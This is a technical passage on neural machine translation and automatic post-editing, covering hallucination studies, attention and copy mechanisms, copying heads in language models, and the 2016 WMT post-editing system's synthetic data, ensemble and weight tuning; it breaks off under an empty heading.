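An ordinary test set would not have revealed any of this. On German–English TED talks, the model trained on clean data scored 33.65 BLEU, and the four others scored between 33.26 and 34.03. To find the problem, a developer has to search the training data for repeated sources and repeated translations, or look for the same patterns in the output.

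The errors can also multiply when developers use one model to make training data for another. In distillation, a new model learns from an existing model's translations instead of human ones. In back-translation, a model translates target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs. Raunak and colleagues used a program to count hallucinations in such data. The program flags a translation if it is among the 1 per cent least similar in meaning to its source and also either repeats a phrase unusually often or appears as the translation of several different sources.

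The original TED data had 41 flagged pairs. Retranslating it for distillation raised the count to 120 with the model trained on clean data and to 688 with the model trained on shared wrong translations. The other three models trained on noisy data gave between 119 and 136, about the same as the model trained on clean data. For back-translation, the models translated a million English sentences. The model trained on shared wrong translations produced 7,280 flagged outputs, and the one trained on entirely different wrong pairs produced 5,009. The two models trained on noise with repeated sources produced only 3 and 12.

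The program probably undercounts hallucinations. It can flag only the least similar 1 per cent of outputs, so it missed most oscillatory hallucinations, which fell outside that group. Raunak and colleagues did not train new models on this data, so it is unknown how much the errors would grow in the next generation of models.

### What marks a hallucination inside the model

If hallucinations come from relying too much on the prefix, the source share should be low while a model is hallucinating. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) induced hallucinations in a German–English model by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix. They measured the shares by a different method, which tracks how much each token's vector contributes to each layer's output. As expected, the source share was much lower than in undisturbed translations.

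Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, came to a different conclusion. They left the prefix alone and altered English source sentences by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting a token at the start. This gave them 2,200 cases in which an English–Chinese model translated the original reasonably well but hallucinated on the altered version. With relevance propagation, the method of Voita and colleagues, they compared three hypotheses about what happens during a hallucination:

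- Low source contribution: the source as a whole has too little influence.
- Local source contribution: a small number of source tokens supply most of the influence.
- Static source contribution: the influence stays on the same source tokens from step to step, whereas in a normal translation it moves through the sentence.

Contrary to the first hypothesis, the source share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. The second hypothesis held up, since the proportion of source tokens with a high contribution was lower by more than one standard deviation. The influence was concentrated near the beginning of the source, even when the misspelling or capital letter was elsewhere. The static pattern was the strongest, with similarity between successive steps higher by 3.2 standard deviations in repetitive or otherwise degenerate hallucinations and by 2.2 in the more fluent ones.

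Xu and colleagues then checked whether these patterns also appear when a model hallucinates on unaltered text. They trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on the altered sentences and tested it on 831 translations of unaltered text that bilingual annotators had labelled. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was 81.2 for German–English and 86.4 for English–Chinese. Without the measure of static contribution, the scores fell to 50.7 and 58.3. Without the measure of how much each of the first and last source tokens contributed, they fell only to 74.4 and 85.3. COMET-QE, a quality estimator that works without a reference translation, scored 71.8 and 48.9.

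Hallucinations made up 36 per cent of those 831 translations, far more than in ordinary use. When Xu and colleagues ran the classifier on 10,000 news sentences, nine of its twenty most confident detections were real hallucinations. The classifier works better for choosing sentences for a person to check than as an automatic filter.

The conflicting findings on the source share may come from how the researchers induced hallucinations. Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues disturbed the prefix and found a low share, while Xu and colleagues disturbed the source and did not. A misleading prefix could lead the decoder to continue it, and a damaged source could leave the decoder fixed on a few source tokens, with unrelated text as the result in both cases. Ferrando and colleagues also used a different attribution method, which may explain part of the disagreement. For hallucinations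 on unaltered text, the evidence is stronger for the static pattern, in which the decoder stays fixed on a few source tokens. A high source share therefore does not prove that a translation is faithful, since the influence may all come from the same few words.

### Language-model translators in 2026

All these experiments used encoder-decoder models from 2020 to 2023, some trained on small datasets, so their hallucination rates are weak evidence about current systems. Language models also fail in ways that models trained only to translate do not, such as refusing, answering in the wrong language, or adding comments.

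In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted all such failures, and any other unfaithful translation, as hallucinations. They tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from 2024, on about 900 English sentences per language and used another language model to judge the results. The hallucination rates were 19 per cent for Chinese, 29 for Russian, 31 for Japanese and 42 for Arabic. These figures are not comparable with those of Wang and Sennrich, whose definition covers only fluent, unrelated text.

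Some of the failures happened because the model never properly began to translate. Wu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small group of features that are active when translation begins. Strengthening one of them lowered the failure rate from 19 to 10 per cent for Chinese and from 42 to 29 per cent for Arabic. Switching off the group in one layer raised the rate for Chinese by 48 percentage points. The features therefore have a causal effect, but some failures remained after strengthening, so failure to start is only part of the problem. The findings also held for a larger Gemma model but not for Llama models.

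Larger commercial systems do well in widely used languages and much worse in some others. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families on 2,100 sentences, mostly about medicine and the pandemic, in 36 languages. For major languages such as French, Hindi and Swahili, at least one system was good enough to use both to and from English. From English into the least-resourced languages, including Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, some systems scored below 5 BLEU.

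Bansal and colleagues take such low scores as a sign that the language models are hallucinating. That is plausible, but a clumsy translation that follows the source could score just as badly, so BLEU alone cannot show how often the models hallucinate. Blank outputs, refusals, repeated strings and text in the wrong language were unmistakable failures. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote everything in Sorani, another variety of Kurdish.

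Nearly all systems translated better into English than out of it. Ferrando and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in an older multilingual model, where the source share was much lower from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the opposite direction. They suggested that a prefix in a language that was rare in the training data may act like a disturbed prefix and weaken the influence of the source. Nobody has tested whether this also explains the failures of current language models.

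In better-resourced languages, the remaining additions can be small and hard to notice. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe cases from their work at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. Some outputs are entirely detached from the source, such as an apology for not translating a sentence with swear words. Others put an introduction like "Translation into Italian:" before a correct translation. The company's automatic post-editing system also produced additions. In the most difficult cases, a fluent and largely correct translation contains a few extra words that fit the context. One English sentence referred to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming the country, and the Dutch translation named North Korea. The guess may be right, but a client might have had reasons for leaving the name out.

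Vasileva and Sim chose much of their test material because it was likely to produce errors, so they do not give a rate for ordinary use. In one set of 197 English–Italian segments, translated in 2023, professional translators commented on additions in 22. To find these automatically, Vasileva and Sim used a word aligner, a program that links each word of a translation to its counterpart in the source, and flagged every run of two or more unlinked words. This method found 17 of the 22 additions but also flagged 59 segments that had none. It missed single-word additions, such as "mozzafiato" ("breathtaking"), which one translation added to describe a view of the sea.

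Most of the 59 false alarms came from alignment errors and ordinary differences between the languages, such as "get" becoming "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal"). Three were explicitation, in which a translator spells out what the source only implies. Good human translators do this deliberately, and newer language models do it too. One translated "Al's was around the corner" using "il negozio di Al" ("Al's shop"), which an Italian reader needs to make sense of the sentence. Neither "shop" nor "North Korea" has a counterpart in the source, so checking for unmatched words cannot separate the helpful addition from the risky one.

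## How attention and copying carry input words into the output

An encoder-decoder post-editor generates the whole sentence again, including the words it leaves unchanged. It chooses every token from its full vocabulary, so it can damage words that were already right. A person correcting the menu example would leave "Tastaturbefehlssatz" alone and type only the changes.

The network's first layer replaces each token with a vector, and all later layers work on vectors, so the network never compares strings. To reproduce an input token, the encoder has to preserve which token it was, the decoder has to retrieve that information at the right step, and the output layer has to give the same token the highest logit. The model has to learn all of this from examples. As Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz put it in 2016, the encoder-decoder framework "abstracts away from any string representations",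 which makes faithfulness to the input's wording hard to enforce from inside the network.

In *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) measured how hard exact copying is. They invented 200 rules, such as turning "a b c d x e f" into "c d x g", where x stands for any string of up to 15 random symbols. They trained models on 100 examples of each rule and tested them on 100 new ones, counting an output as correct only if every symbol was right.

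| Task (% correct) | No attention | Attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the string out | 100 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Copy one string | 3.3 | 69.4 | 93.7 |
| Copy one string twice | 1.5 | 22.3 | 98.3 |
| Copy one of two strings | 2.9 | 40.7 | 68.2 |
| Copy both strings | 0.0 | 2.6 | 77.5 |

CopyNet, Gu and colleagues' own model, has a separate mechanism for copying. All three models were small recurrent networks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current systems perform. Random symbols are also harder to copy than real sentences, where earlier words help predict the next one. But the models without a copy mechanism followed the rules well when there was nothing to copy, so their difficulty was with copying.

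### The attention formula

The model without attention has to copy from a single vector that summarizes the whole input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention to remove this bottleneck. For output word i, the calculation has three parts:

1. Score each input position j: eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)
2. Turn the scores into weights: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)
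3. Add up the weighted vectors: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the encoder's vector for input word j, and sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's state just before it writes word i. The function a is a small network trained with the rest of the model to learn which input positions match which states. The second line is the softmax function again. For three input words with scores 2, 1 and 0, the context vector cᵢ is 0.67h₁ + 0.24h₂ + 0.09h₃. The decoder predicts the next word from this vector, its own state and the previous word.

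On English–French news, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The gain was largest on long sentences. One test sentence defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The model without attention translated the beginning correctly but ended with "en fonction de son état de santé" ("depending on his state of health").

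Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz argued in 2016 that attention also helps a model learn when to copy, because the decoder can look at the vector for one particular word. They did not test this separately, but Gu and colleagues found that attention raised accuracy on a single string from 3.3 to 69.4 per cent, which supports the argument. Attention isn't enough for strict copying, though, as accuracy fell to 2.6 per cent with two strings.

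Part of the reason may be that attention blends vectors. Blending helps with translation. In a French translation of "the man", the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows "the". Bahdanau and colleagues' model attended to both English words and correctly produced "l'homme". A copied word, however, has to come from one position, and a blend of several vectors may no longer identify it.

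### Explicit copy mechanisms

CopyNet lets the decoder copy words from the input as well as generate them from a vocabulary. At each step it computes a generation score for every word in the vocabulary and a copying score for every position in the input, then puts all the scores through one softmax. If a word is in both the vocabulary and the input, its generation and copying probabilities are added. Suppose a word has a generation score of 1 and occurs once in the input, with a copying score of 2. The exponentials of these scores are 2.7 and 7.4. If the exponentials of all the other scores add up to 20, the word's probability is 10.1/30.1, or 0.34. Without the copying score it would be 2.7/22.7, or 0.12.

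After copying a word, CopyNet also feeds the encoder's vector for that word's position in the input into the next step. The vector carries information about location as well as meaning, and Gu and colleagues think this helps the decoder move to the next input word and so copy a whole phrase in order.

The pointer-generator network of See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, which summarizes news articles, has a simpler design. It reuses the attention weights as copying probabilities and computes a generation share, p, between 0 and 1 at every step:

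P(w) = p × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p) × (total attention on the positions where w occurs)

Suppose the generation share is 0.6, a word's vocabulary probability is 0.05, and the attention weight on that word in the input is 0.7. The word's final probability is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.31, about six times its vocabulary probability. If the word were missing from the vocabulary, it would still get 0.28. Unlike ordinary attention, this formula requires comparing strings to find the positions where the word appears in the input.

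With the same share, a word that isn't in the input keeps 0.6 of its vocabulary probability, which is equivalent to adding −0.51 to its log-probability. A string-matching penalty has a similar effect, but the network sets a new share at every step and gives the remaining probability, here 0.4, to the input words it is attending to. A fixed penalty on new words favours all input words equally, including those that make no sense at that point in the sentence.

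For See and colleagues, a major benefit of copying was that the model could write names outside its 50,000-word vocabulary. Their model without the pointer summarized an article about Nigeria's new president, Muhammadu Buhari, without being able to write his name, and predicted that his administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy". The pointer-generator got the name right and dropped the false prediction. (Subword units reduce this need for copying, although a model can still get the pieces of a name wrong.)

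A summary can copy its words correctly and still get the content wrong. In the pointer-generator's summary, which See and colleagues describe as accurate, Buhari plans to "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". In the article, he plans to fight corruption across the country and curb violence in the northeast. The model joined two copied phrases into a claim the article does not make. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, found more such errors in grammatical summaries and traced them to attention moving wrongly from one part of the article to another.

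### How training data teaches copying

CopyNet and the pointer-generator learn when to copy from the same objective that trains the rest of the model, which is to make the reference text probable. In CopyNet, if the next reference word occurs in the input, copying adds to its probability, so training strengthens the copying scores. If the word doesn't occur there, copying only takes probability away from it, so training weakens those scores. How much a model copies therefore depends on how often the references in its training data repeat the input.

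Developers of post-editing systems can control how much rewriting a model is exposed to by selecting its training data. For their 2016 system, Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz had only 12,000 real triplets, so they made artificial ones by translating German sentences into English and back. The translation edit rate (TER) between the two German versions was 42.02, compared with 26.22 between drafts and post-edits in the real data. Training on all the artificial triplets would have exposed the model to far more rewriting than human editors do. They therefore selected the ones that most resembled the real triplets, and the smallest set, of about 530,000, had a TER of 25.28.

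Training can also make a model copy too much. Chawla and colleagues report that pointer-generators eventually learn to copy from the article most of the time, although the task calls for new wording. Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suggests that the network learns to copy early in training and is then trained too little on generating words. This hypothesis fits the way the mixture works, because once copying supplies most of a word's probability, improving the vocabulary probability does little to reduce the training loss.

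### Learned copying in a post-editor

Over-copying is less of a danger in post-editing. *Learning to Copy for Automatic Post-Editing* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that human editors kept more than 80 per cent of the draft's words in the WMT data for 2016 and 2017. The hard part is knowing which words to keep. In the paper's example, the English source is "I ate a cake yesterday" and the German draft is "Ich esse einen Hamburger" ("I am eating a hamburger"). The draft is good German, so a model can find the errors only by comparing it with the source.

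Huang and colleagues therefore changed CopyNet so that its encoder reads the source and the draft as one long sequence, which lets words in each attend to words in the other. They also added a predictor that gives every draft word a copying score between 0 and 1. For training, a draft word is labelled 1 if it belongs to the longest common subsequence of the draft and the human post-edit, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Otherwise it is labelled 0. Here "Ich" and "einen" get 1, and "esse" and "Hamburger" get 0.

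The model multiplies its attention scores for draft words by these copying scores before the softmax. Suppose two draft words have attention scores of 3 and 2. If we ignore all other positions, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the predictor gives them copying scores of 0.1 and 0.9, their attention scores become 0.3 and 1.8, and their weights become 0.18 and 0.82. The decoder can still use the first word, but it now draws mostly on the second.

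The full model scored 18.60 TER on drafts from a phrase-based system, with the 2016 and 2017 test sets combined, compared with 19.19 for a standard two-encoder model with CopyNet and 24.62 for the uncorrected drafts. Most of the improvement over CopyNet came from reading the two texts together, without which TER rose to 19.07. Removing the copy mechanism from a slightly simpler version raised TER only from 18.77 to 18.85, so the attention layers could apparently do most of the copying without it.

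The predictor labelled 85.09 per cent of draft words correctly, but marking every word for copying would already be right more than 80 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues also measured copying accuracy, which counts a draft word as correctly copied only if it appears at the same positions in the output as in the human post-edit. Copying accuracy was 64.72 per cent for CopyNet and 65.61 per cent for the full model. They conclude that putting words in the right place is harder than choosing them. But the measure exaggerates the difficulty, because one extra word near the beginning of a sentence shifts every later word by one position, and those words all count as wrong even if their order is correct.

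Drafts from a neural system were better to begin with and left little room for improvement. They started at 15.08 TER, which the CopyNet model worsened slightly to 15.12 and the full model improved only to 14.88.

### Hard monotonic attention

Ordinary (soft) attention spreads its weight over all positions and can move anywhere. Hard monotonic attention points at exactly one draft token and moves only from left to right. In their 2017 comparison, Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz borrowed hard monotonic attention from a model that inflects words because they expected it to keep a post-editor closer to the draft.

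The output vocabulary has one extra symbol, STEP. The pointer starts at the first draft token. At each step the decoder writes either a word, which leaves the pointer where it is, or STEP, which moves the pointer one token to the right. The software removes the STEP symbols at the end.

To train such a model, its developers have to insert STEP symbols into the human post-edits. They find the longest common subsequence of draft and post-edit, which divides the changes into matches, insertions and deletions, and then apply these rules:

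- For a match, write STEP and then the word.
- For an inserted word, write only the word.
- For a deleted word, write only STEP.
- If the finished sequence begins with STEP, remove it, because the pointer is already at the first token.

In the menu example, with each word as one token and the deletion of "festlegen" placed before the insertions, the training sequence is:

Wählen STEP Sie STEP einen STEP Tastaturbefehlssatz STEP im STEP Menü STEP " Satz STEP . "

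After "Menü", the decoder moves to the input word "festlegen" and writes a quotation mark and "Satz" while pointing at it. It then moves to the full stop, copies it and adds the closing quotation mark.

During decoding, the output may end only when the pointer has reached the end of the draft. After that, the decoder may not write STEP again, but it can still add words. These rules restore some of what the phrase-based decoder's record of translated words provided, since the model can no longer stop halfway through the draft. However, the decoder can still delete any draft word by stepping over it. It also doesn't copy matched words automatically, but has to pick each one from the whole vocabulary.

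The pointer also cannot move backward. When an editor moves a word, the training sequence records the move as a deletion and an insertion, so the model has to learn to write the word while pointing at something else. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz therefore also built a version in which the decoder receives both the vector at the pointer and an ordinary soft-attention context vector.

### Dual attention over source and draft

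None of these pointer models restored "Satz" in the menu example, because they received only the draft. A model with dual attention has one encoder for the draft and another for the source. At each step it applies the attention formula to each encoder separately and joins the two context vectors end to end:

cᵢ = [cᵢ(draft); cᵢ(source)]

The decoder then learns how much to use each half. When the dual model corrected the menu example, its attention to the draft followed the text closely from left to right. Its attention to the source mostly stayed at the end of the sentence and moved to "Set" when the decoder had to find the missing word.

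Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz compared five designs on the 2016 test set of 2,000 sentences, whose uncorrected drafts score 24.76 TER. They measured the distance from each output to the human post-edit and to the draft, and counted how many sentences each model changed, how many it improved and how many it made worse.

| Model | TER to human post-edit | TER to draft | Changed | Improved | Worsened |
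|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only, soft attention | 22.27 | 12.01 | 1,575 | 871 | 399 |
| Draft only, hard attention | 22.72 | 9.48 | 1,479 | 783 | 362 |
| Draft only, hard and soft | 22.10 | 11.57 | 1,564 | 897 | 371 |
| Dual attention | 20.69 | 15.98 | 1,668 | 1,020 | 379 |
| Dual and hard attention | 20.87 | 13.62 | 1,688 | 1,044 | 388 |

The model with hard attention alone would rank as the most faithful of the five if distance from the draft were the only measure, but it was the worst post-editor. The dual model edited about two-thirds more and came two TER points closer to the human version, because it could use the source to find errors that the other models could not detect.

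Adding hard attention to the dual model reduced editing by about 15 per cent and worsened TER against the human post-edit by 0.18 points. On the development set, TER worsened by only 0.04 points, so the two models come about equally close to the human version. For every 100 edits, the output of the model with hard attention ended up about 29 edits closer to the human post-edit, compared with about 25 for the dual model alone. Making fewer edits is useful if a person has to check them afterwards.

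The reduction came from smaller edits, since the dual model with hard attention changed 20 more sentences than the one without. Hard attention therefore makes the model change less within a sentence but does not help it identify sentences that need no correction.

Combining four separately trained dual-attention models cut the number of worsened sentences from 379 to 322 and lowered TER to 19.92. Models with hard attention gained less from being combined, reaching a TER of 20.34. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz suggest that models which stay closer to the draft differ less from one another, so combining them helps less.

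### What attention weights reveal about the input

Attention weights can be a poor guide to which input word each output word came from. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) tested a German–English Transformer, the type of model behind most current systems. For each layer, they linked every English word to the German word with the highest attention weight, averaged across the layer's attention units, called heads. They then compared these links with human alignments of 508 sentence pairs. Even the best layer had an alignment error rate of 47.7 per cent, against 21.0 per cent for GIZA++, an older word aligner.

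In about 60 per cent of the errors, the highest weight was on the full stop or the end-of-sentence token, neither of which is related to the word in question. To find out why, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured how much each prediction depended on the source and on the prefix. They repeatedly added a little random noise to the vectors of the source tokens and calculated how much the probability of the next word varied, then did the same with the prefix. The more the probability varies, the more the prediction depends on the disturbed text.

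In one example sentence, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, as expected after "ladies and", while the first piece of the surname "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source. For words that relied on the prefix, attention also tended to fall on the final tokens. Across the test set, 49 per cent of prepositions and similar words had more than half of their attention there, compared with 7 per cent of numbers.

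The explanation is that a Transformer's attention weights multiply value vectors, which each head computes from the encoder's output, and the value vectors of these final tokens had a length close to zero. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the end token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a noun, whose value vector has length 5. The end token contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the noun contributes one of length 1. If nearly all the weight is on the end token, almost nothing from the source reaches the decoder at that step, and the decoder has to base its prediction on the prefix.

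This could also explain why the dual-attention post-editor's attention to the source stayed at the end of the sentence until it was needed. However, that model was recurrent and nobody measured its vectors, so the resemblance may be superficial.

Attention weights are thus a poor guide to which input word produced an output word, but they can help show when a model is ignoring its source. To use them this way, a developer first has to find out which token the model attends to when it ignores the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained five models from different random starting points, and one of them used the full stop instead of the end-of-sentence token. Their detailed evidence comes from one sentence, and they did not test whether changing the attention weights would change the predictions.

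### Copying heads in language models

In a decoder-only language model, the same heads attend to the instructions, the source, the draft and the output, so the attention weights are even harder to interpret. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a speech-translation system that uses the eight heads of a Gemma model that best link output words to source words. Even in these heads, only 17 per cent of the attention fell on source tokens, and 81 per cent fell on other parts of the prompt. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies some heads that concentrate on source words and others that concentrate on cues such as language names and colons.

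Language models also develop heads that copy. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "waxwing" appeared earlier as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just written "w" again, the head raises the probability of "ax". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, call these token induction heads and identify a second type, concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and carry the meaning of the whole word.

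To find the heads that copy whole words and those that copy single tokens, researchers gave models a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, then began the same sequence again. They took one head's output just before the word was due to return and inserted it into a run where the model had not seen the sequence before. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, the head was probably copying the whole word, since a head that copies token by token would raise the probability of only the first. To find token-copying heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token.

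Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group of heads by replacing its outputs with their averages. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating word lists and producing synonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. Disabling the token heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate. The model could copy ordinary English words in either case, because it could use their spelling or their meaning. The results were similar for Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B and less clear for Pythia-6.9B.

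With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it should have copied. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Feucht and colleagues describe this as copying the meaning without getting every token right, but the output also omitted "not without pleasure", which is part of the meaning. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short program, rewrote its loop in a more compact form.

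These outputs look much like over-editing. A language model that post-edits a good draft could copy it word for word through the token heads or paraphrase it through the concept heads. The experiment involved no drafts or corrections, so it is unknown whether this happens when language models rewrite good drafts.

The concept heads seem to work across languages. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7B translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted those outputs while the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had passed on the meaning and other parts of the model had chosen the language.

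Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division in whole sentences. They compared prompts containing correct example translations with prompts whose examples were in the wrong languages or unrelated to their sources. From this, they identified one group of heads that matters for the choice of language and another that matters for the meaning. The groups overlapped little and were mostly the same in all 20 translation directions. Disabling 1 per cent of the heads badly damaged translation. When Gemma-3-12B translated out of English without its language heads, it mixed several languages in one sentence. Without the meaning heads, it often repeated the source and otherwise translated poorly. An output full of input words can therefore be a sign that translation has failed.

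In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) directly compared translation with copying. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B on 56 directions between eight languages and estimated how much each attention head raised the probability of the correct translation. Several heads were among the 20 most influential in every direction but had much less influence when the task was to repeat a sentence in its own language. This suggests that translation and copying rely on partly different heads. However, the study measured heads only at the last token before the output begins, so it would have missed much of the effect of heads that copy word by word, which act later.

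The heads that Brinton and colleagues found were also used for more than translation. Disabling the ten most helpful ones for each target language lowered BLEU about twice as much as disabling random heads from the same layers, and it also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in a single language. Different methods do not always find the same heads. None of the word-alignment heads that other researchers had reported in a small Qwen model were in either of Lasnier and colleagues' groups.

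## Adding a string-matching penalty to a log-linear combination of models

A string-matching penalty adjusts the scores of candidate tokens after the network has computed them, so a developer can add one to a finished post-editor without retraining it. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz included such a penalty in their entry for the 2016 WMT post-editing task, which beat every other entry by a wide margin. The entry was a weighted combination of the penalty and eight neural models, four that received the draft and four that received the English source.

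The task was to correct German translations of English software documentation, and the references were post-edits by professional translators. Under the rules on WMT's official task page, *Shared Task*, participants could not modify the system that produced the original translations, but they could train on any additional data.

### Building the training data

The organisers supplied 12,000 triplets for training, 1,000 for development and 2,000 for testing. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz considered the training set orders of magnitude too small for a neural model. (Human post-edits are still scarce. Even *LangMark* has only about 30,000 triplets per language on average.) They therefore made artificial triplets from ordinary German text by round-trip translation:

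1. Collect German sentences from the web, keeping only lines that start with a capital letter, end with sentence punctuation and contain at least 30 letters.
2. Train one small language model on German from the task's field and another on general web text, score a billion lines with both, and keep the 10 million that look most like software text.
3. Translate these sentences into English and back into German with two phrase-based systems. With settings chosen for speed, this took about 24 hours.
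4. Use the English version as the source, the German that came back as the draft, and the original German sentence as the post-edit.

The model thus learns to produce the original German, and only its inputs contain translation errors. Those errors come from two quickly built systems run one after the other, so they won't necessarily resemble the errors in real drafts. The two sets of errors may have been more alike than the team could know, because the system behind the real drafts was also phrase-based, as Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) reported in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*.

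To find the artificial triplets that most resembled real ones, Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz described each triplet by its length, its count of each kind of edit, and its TER. They threw out artificial triplets that fell more than 10 per cent outside the range of the real data. For each real triplet, they then picked the nearest artificial one for a small set and the nearest ten for a larger set.

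| Triplets | Number | Words per sentence | Edits per sentence | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 12,000 | 17.9 | 4.7 | 26.2 |
| All artificial | 9,960,000 | 13.5 | 5.7 | 42.0 |
| Larger selection | 4,335,715 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 36.6 |
| Smaller selection | 531,839 | 20.9 | 5.2 | 25.3 |

(One neighbour for each of 12,000 real triplets would give at most 12,000 artificial ones, so the published description must leave something out.)

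The smaller selection matches the real data in how much changes between draft and post-edit, but it was chosen without regard to which words change. A model could therefore learn the right amount of editing from it and still learn the wrong corrections. For a related reason, Wijesiri and colleagues left synthetic data out of their 2026 experiments. They wanted to know what a model can learn from real post-edits, and synthetic data would have masked how inconsistent those are.

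Later teams made their artificial triplets differently. Lopes, Farajian and colleagues (2019), in *Unbabel's Submission to the WMT2019 APE Shared Task*, started from English sentences with existing German translations. They divided these into five parts, translated each part with a model trained on the other four, and used the existing translations as the post-edits. The drafts are therefore real machine translations of real English sentences. But the translators never saw the drafts, so many differences between the drafts and the "post-edits" are only differences in wording.

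Large language models now write many of the corrections used to train post-editors. For *North Small Translate* (2026), an in-house system translated each source sentence and a stronger language model post-edited the result. This pairs real drafts with corrections made for them, but a post-editor trained on these pairs learns to imitate the stronger model's editing habits, including any tendency to over-edit.

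### Training the two kinds of model

The draft models were encoder-decoder networks with attention, trained to turn a German draft into its post-edit. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz trained on the larger selection for four days, in batches of 80 sentences, and saved a snapshot of the model every 10,000 batches. After 300,000 batches they switched to a mixture of the smaller selection and the real triplets, each repeated 20 times. Real data made up about 31 per cent of this mixture. Quality on the development set jumped immediately after the switch. They trained for another 100,000 batches and stopped when the model began to overfit, that is, to fit its training examples at the expense of new ones. When they trained on the smaller data from the start, the model overfitted even earlier.

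They trained the source models in much the same way, to translate the English source directly into the German post-edit. For the second stage, they added about 200,000 English sentences from the software field with their German translations. These models never receive the draft, so they are ordinary translation models trained on post-edited text.

The team kept the four best snapshots from each of the two training runs. This takes much less compute than training four separate models, but snapshots from the same run tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less.

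### Combining the models

At each step, each of the eight models computes a log-probability for every token in the German vocabulary, using its own input and the shared output so far. For each token, the decoder adds up the models' log-probabilities, each multiplied by that model's weight. Beam search then keeps the twelve best partial outputs, and all the models continue from those.

With one draft model and one source model, the score of a candidate token w is:

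score(w) = λ₁ × log P(w | draft, output so far) + λ₂ × log P(w | source, output so far)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are the same for every token and sentence. The models can have different inputs, but they must share an output vocabulary, or the decoder would add scores for different strings.

When one model gives a word a very low probability, adding weighted logarithms penalizes the word more than averaging probabilities does, so even a model with a small weight can keep the word out. Suppose the draft model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the source model gives it 0.001, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.40, so the source model's low probability has little effect. The log-linear score is −1.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.14.

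Combining the models is useful when a draft is fluent but wrong. In the cake and hamburger example, a source model can make "Hamburger" very improbable, but it can't compare the two texts as a network with dual attention can. The models influence one another only through the summed scores and the tokens the decoder picks.

### Tuning the weights

Ensembles of similar models usually give each member the same weight. Equal weights did not work here, because the two kinds of model differ so much in quality. The team borrowed a tuning procedure from phrase-based translation instead and ran it on the 1,000 development triplets:

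1. Decode every sentence with the current weights, and save a list of the best candidates along with the score each model gave them.
2. Adjust the weights so that candidates with a low TER against the human post-edit rank above candidates with a higher TER.
3. Decode again, since the new weights bring up new candidates, and repeat.

Two rounds were enough. For one draft model and one source model, the weights came out at about 0.8 and 0.2.

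The published accounts differ on the second step. The 2016 paper names Batch-MIRA, which shifts the weights a little whenever a worse candidate outscores a better one or comes too close to it. In 2017, Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz wrote that they had used minimum error rate training, which searches directly for the weights whose top-ranked candidates have the lowest total error. The earlier account is more likely to be right because they wrote it soon after the experiments. In both accounts the tuning aims at a lower TER, so the difference matters little to anyone building a similar system.

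### The post-editing penalty

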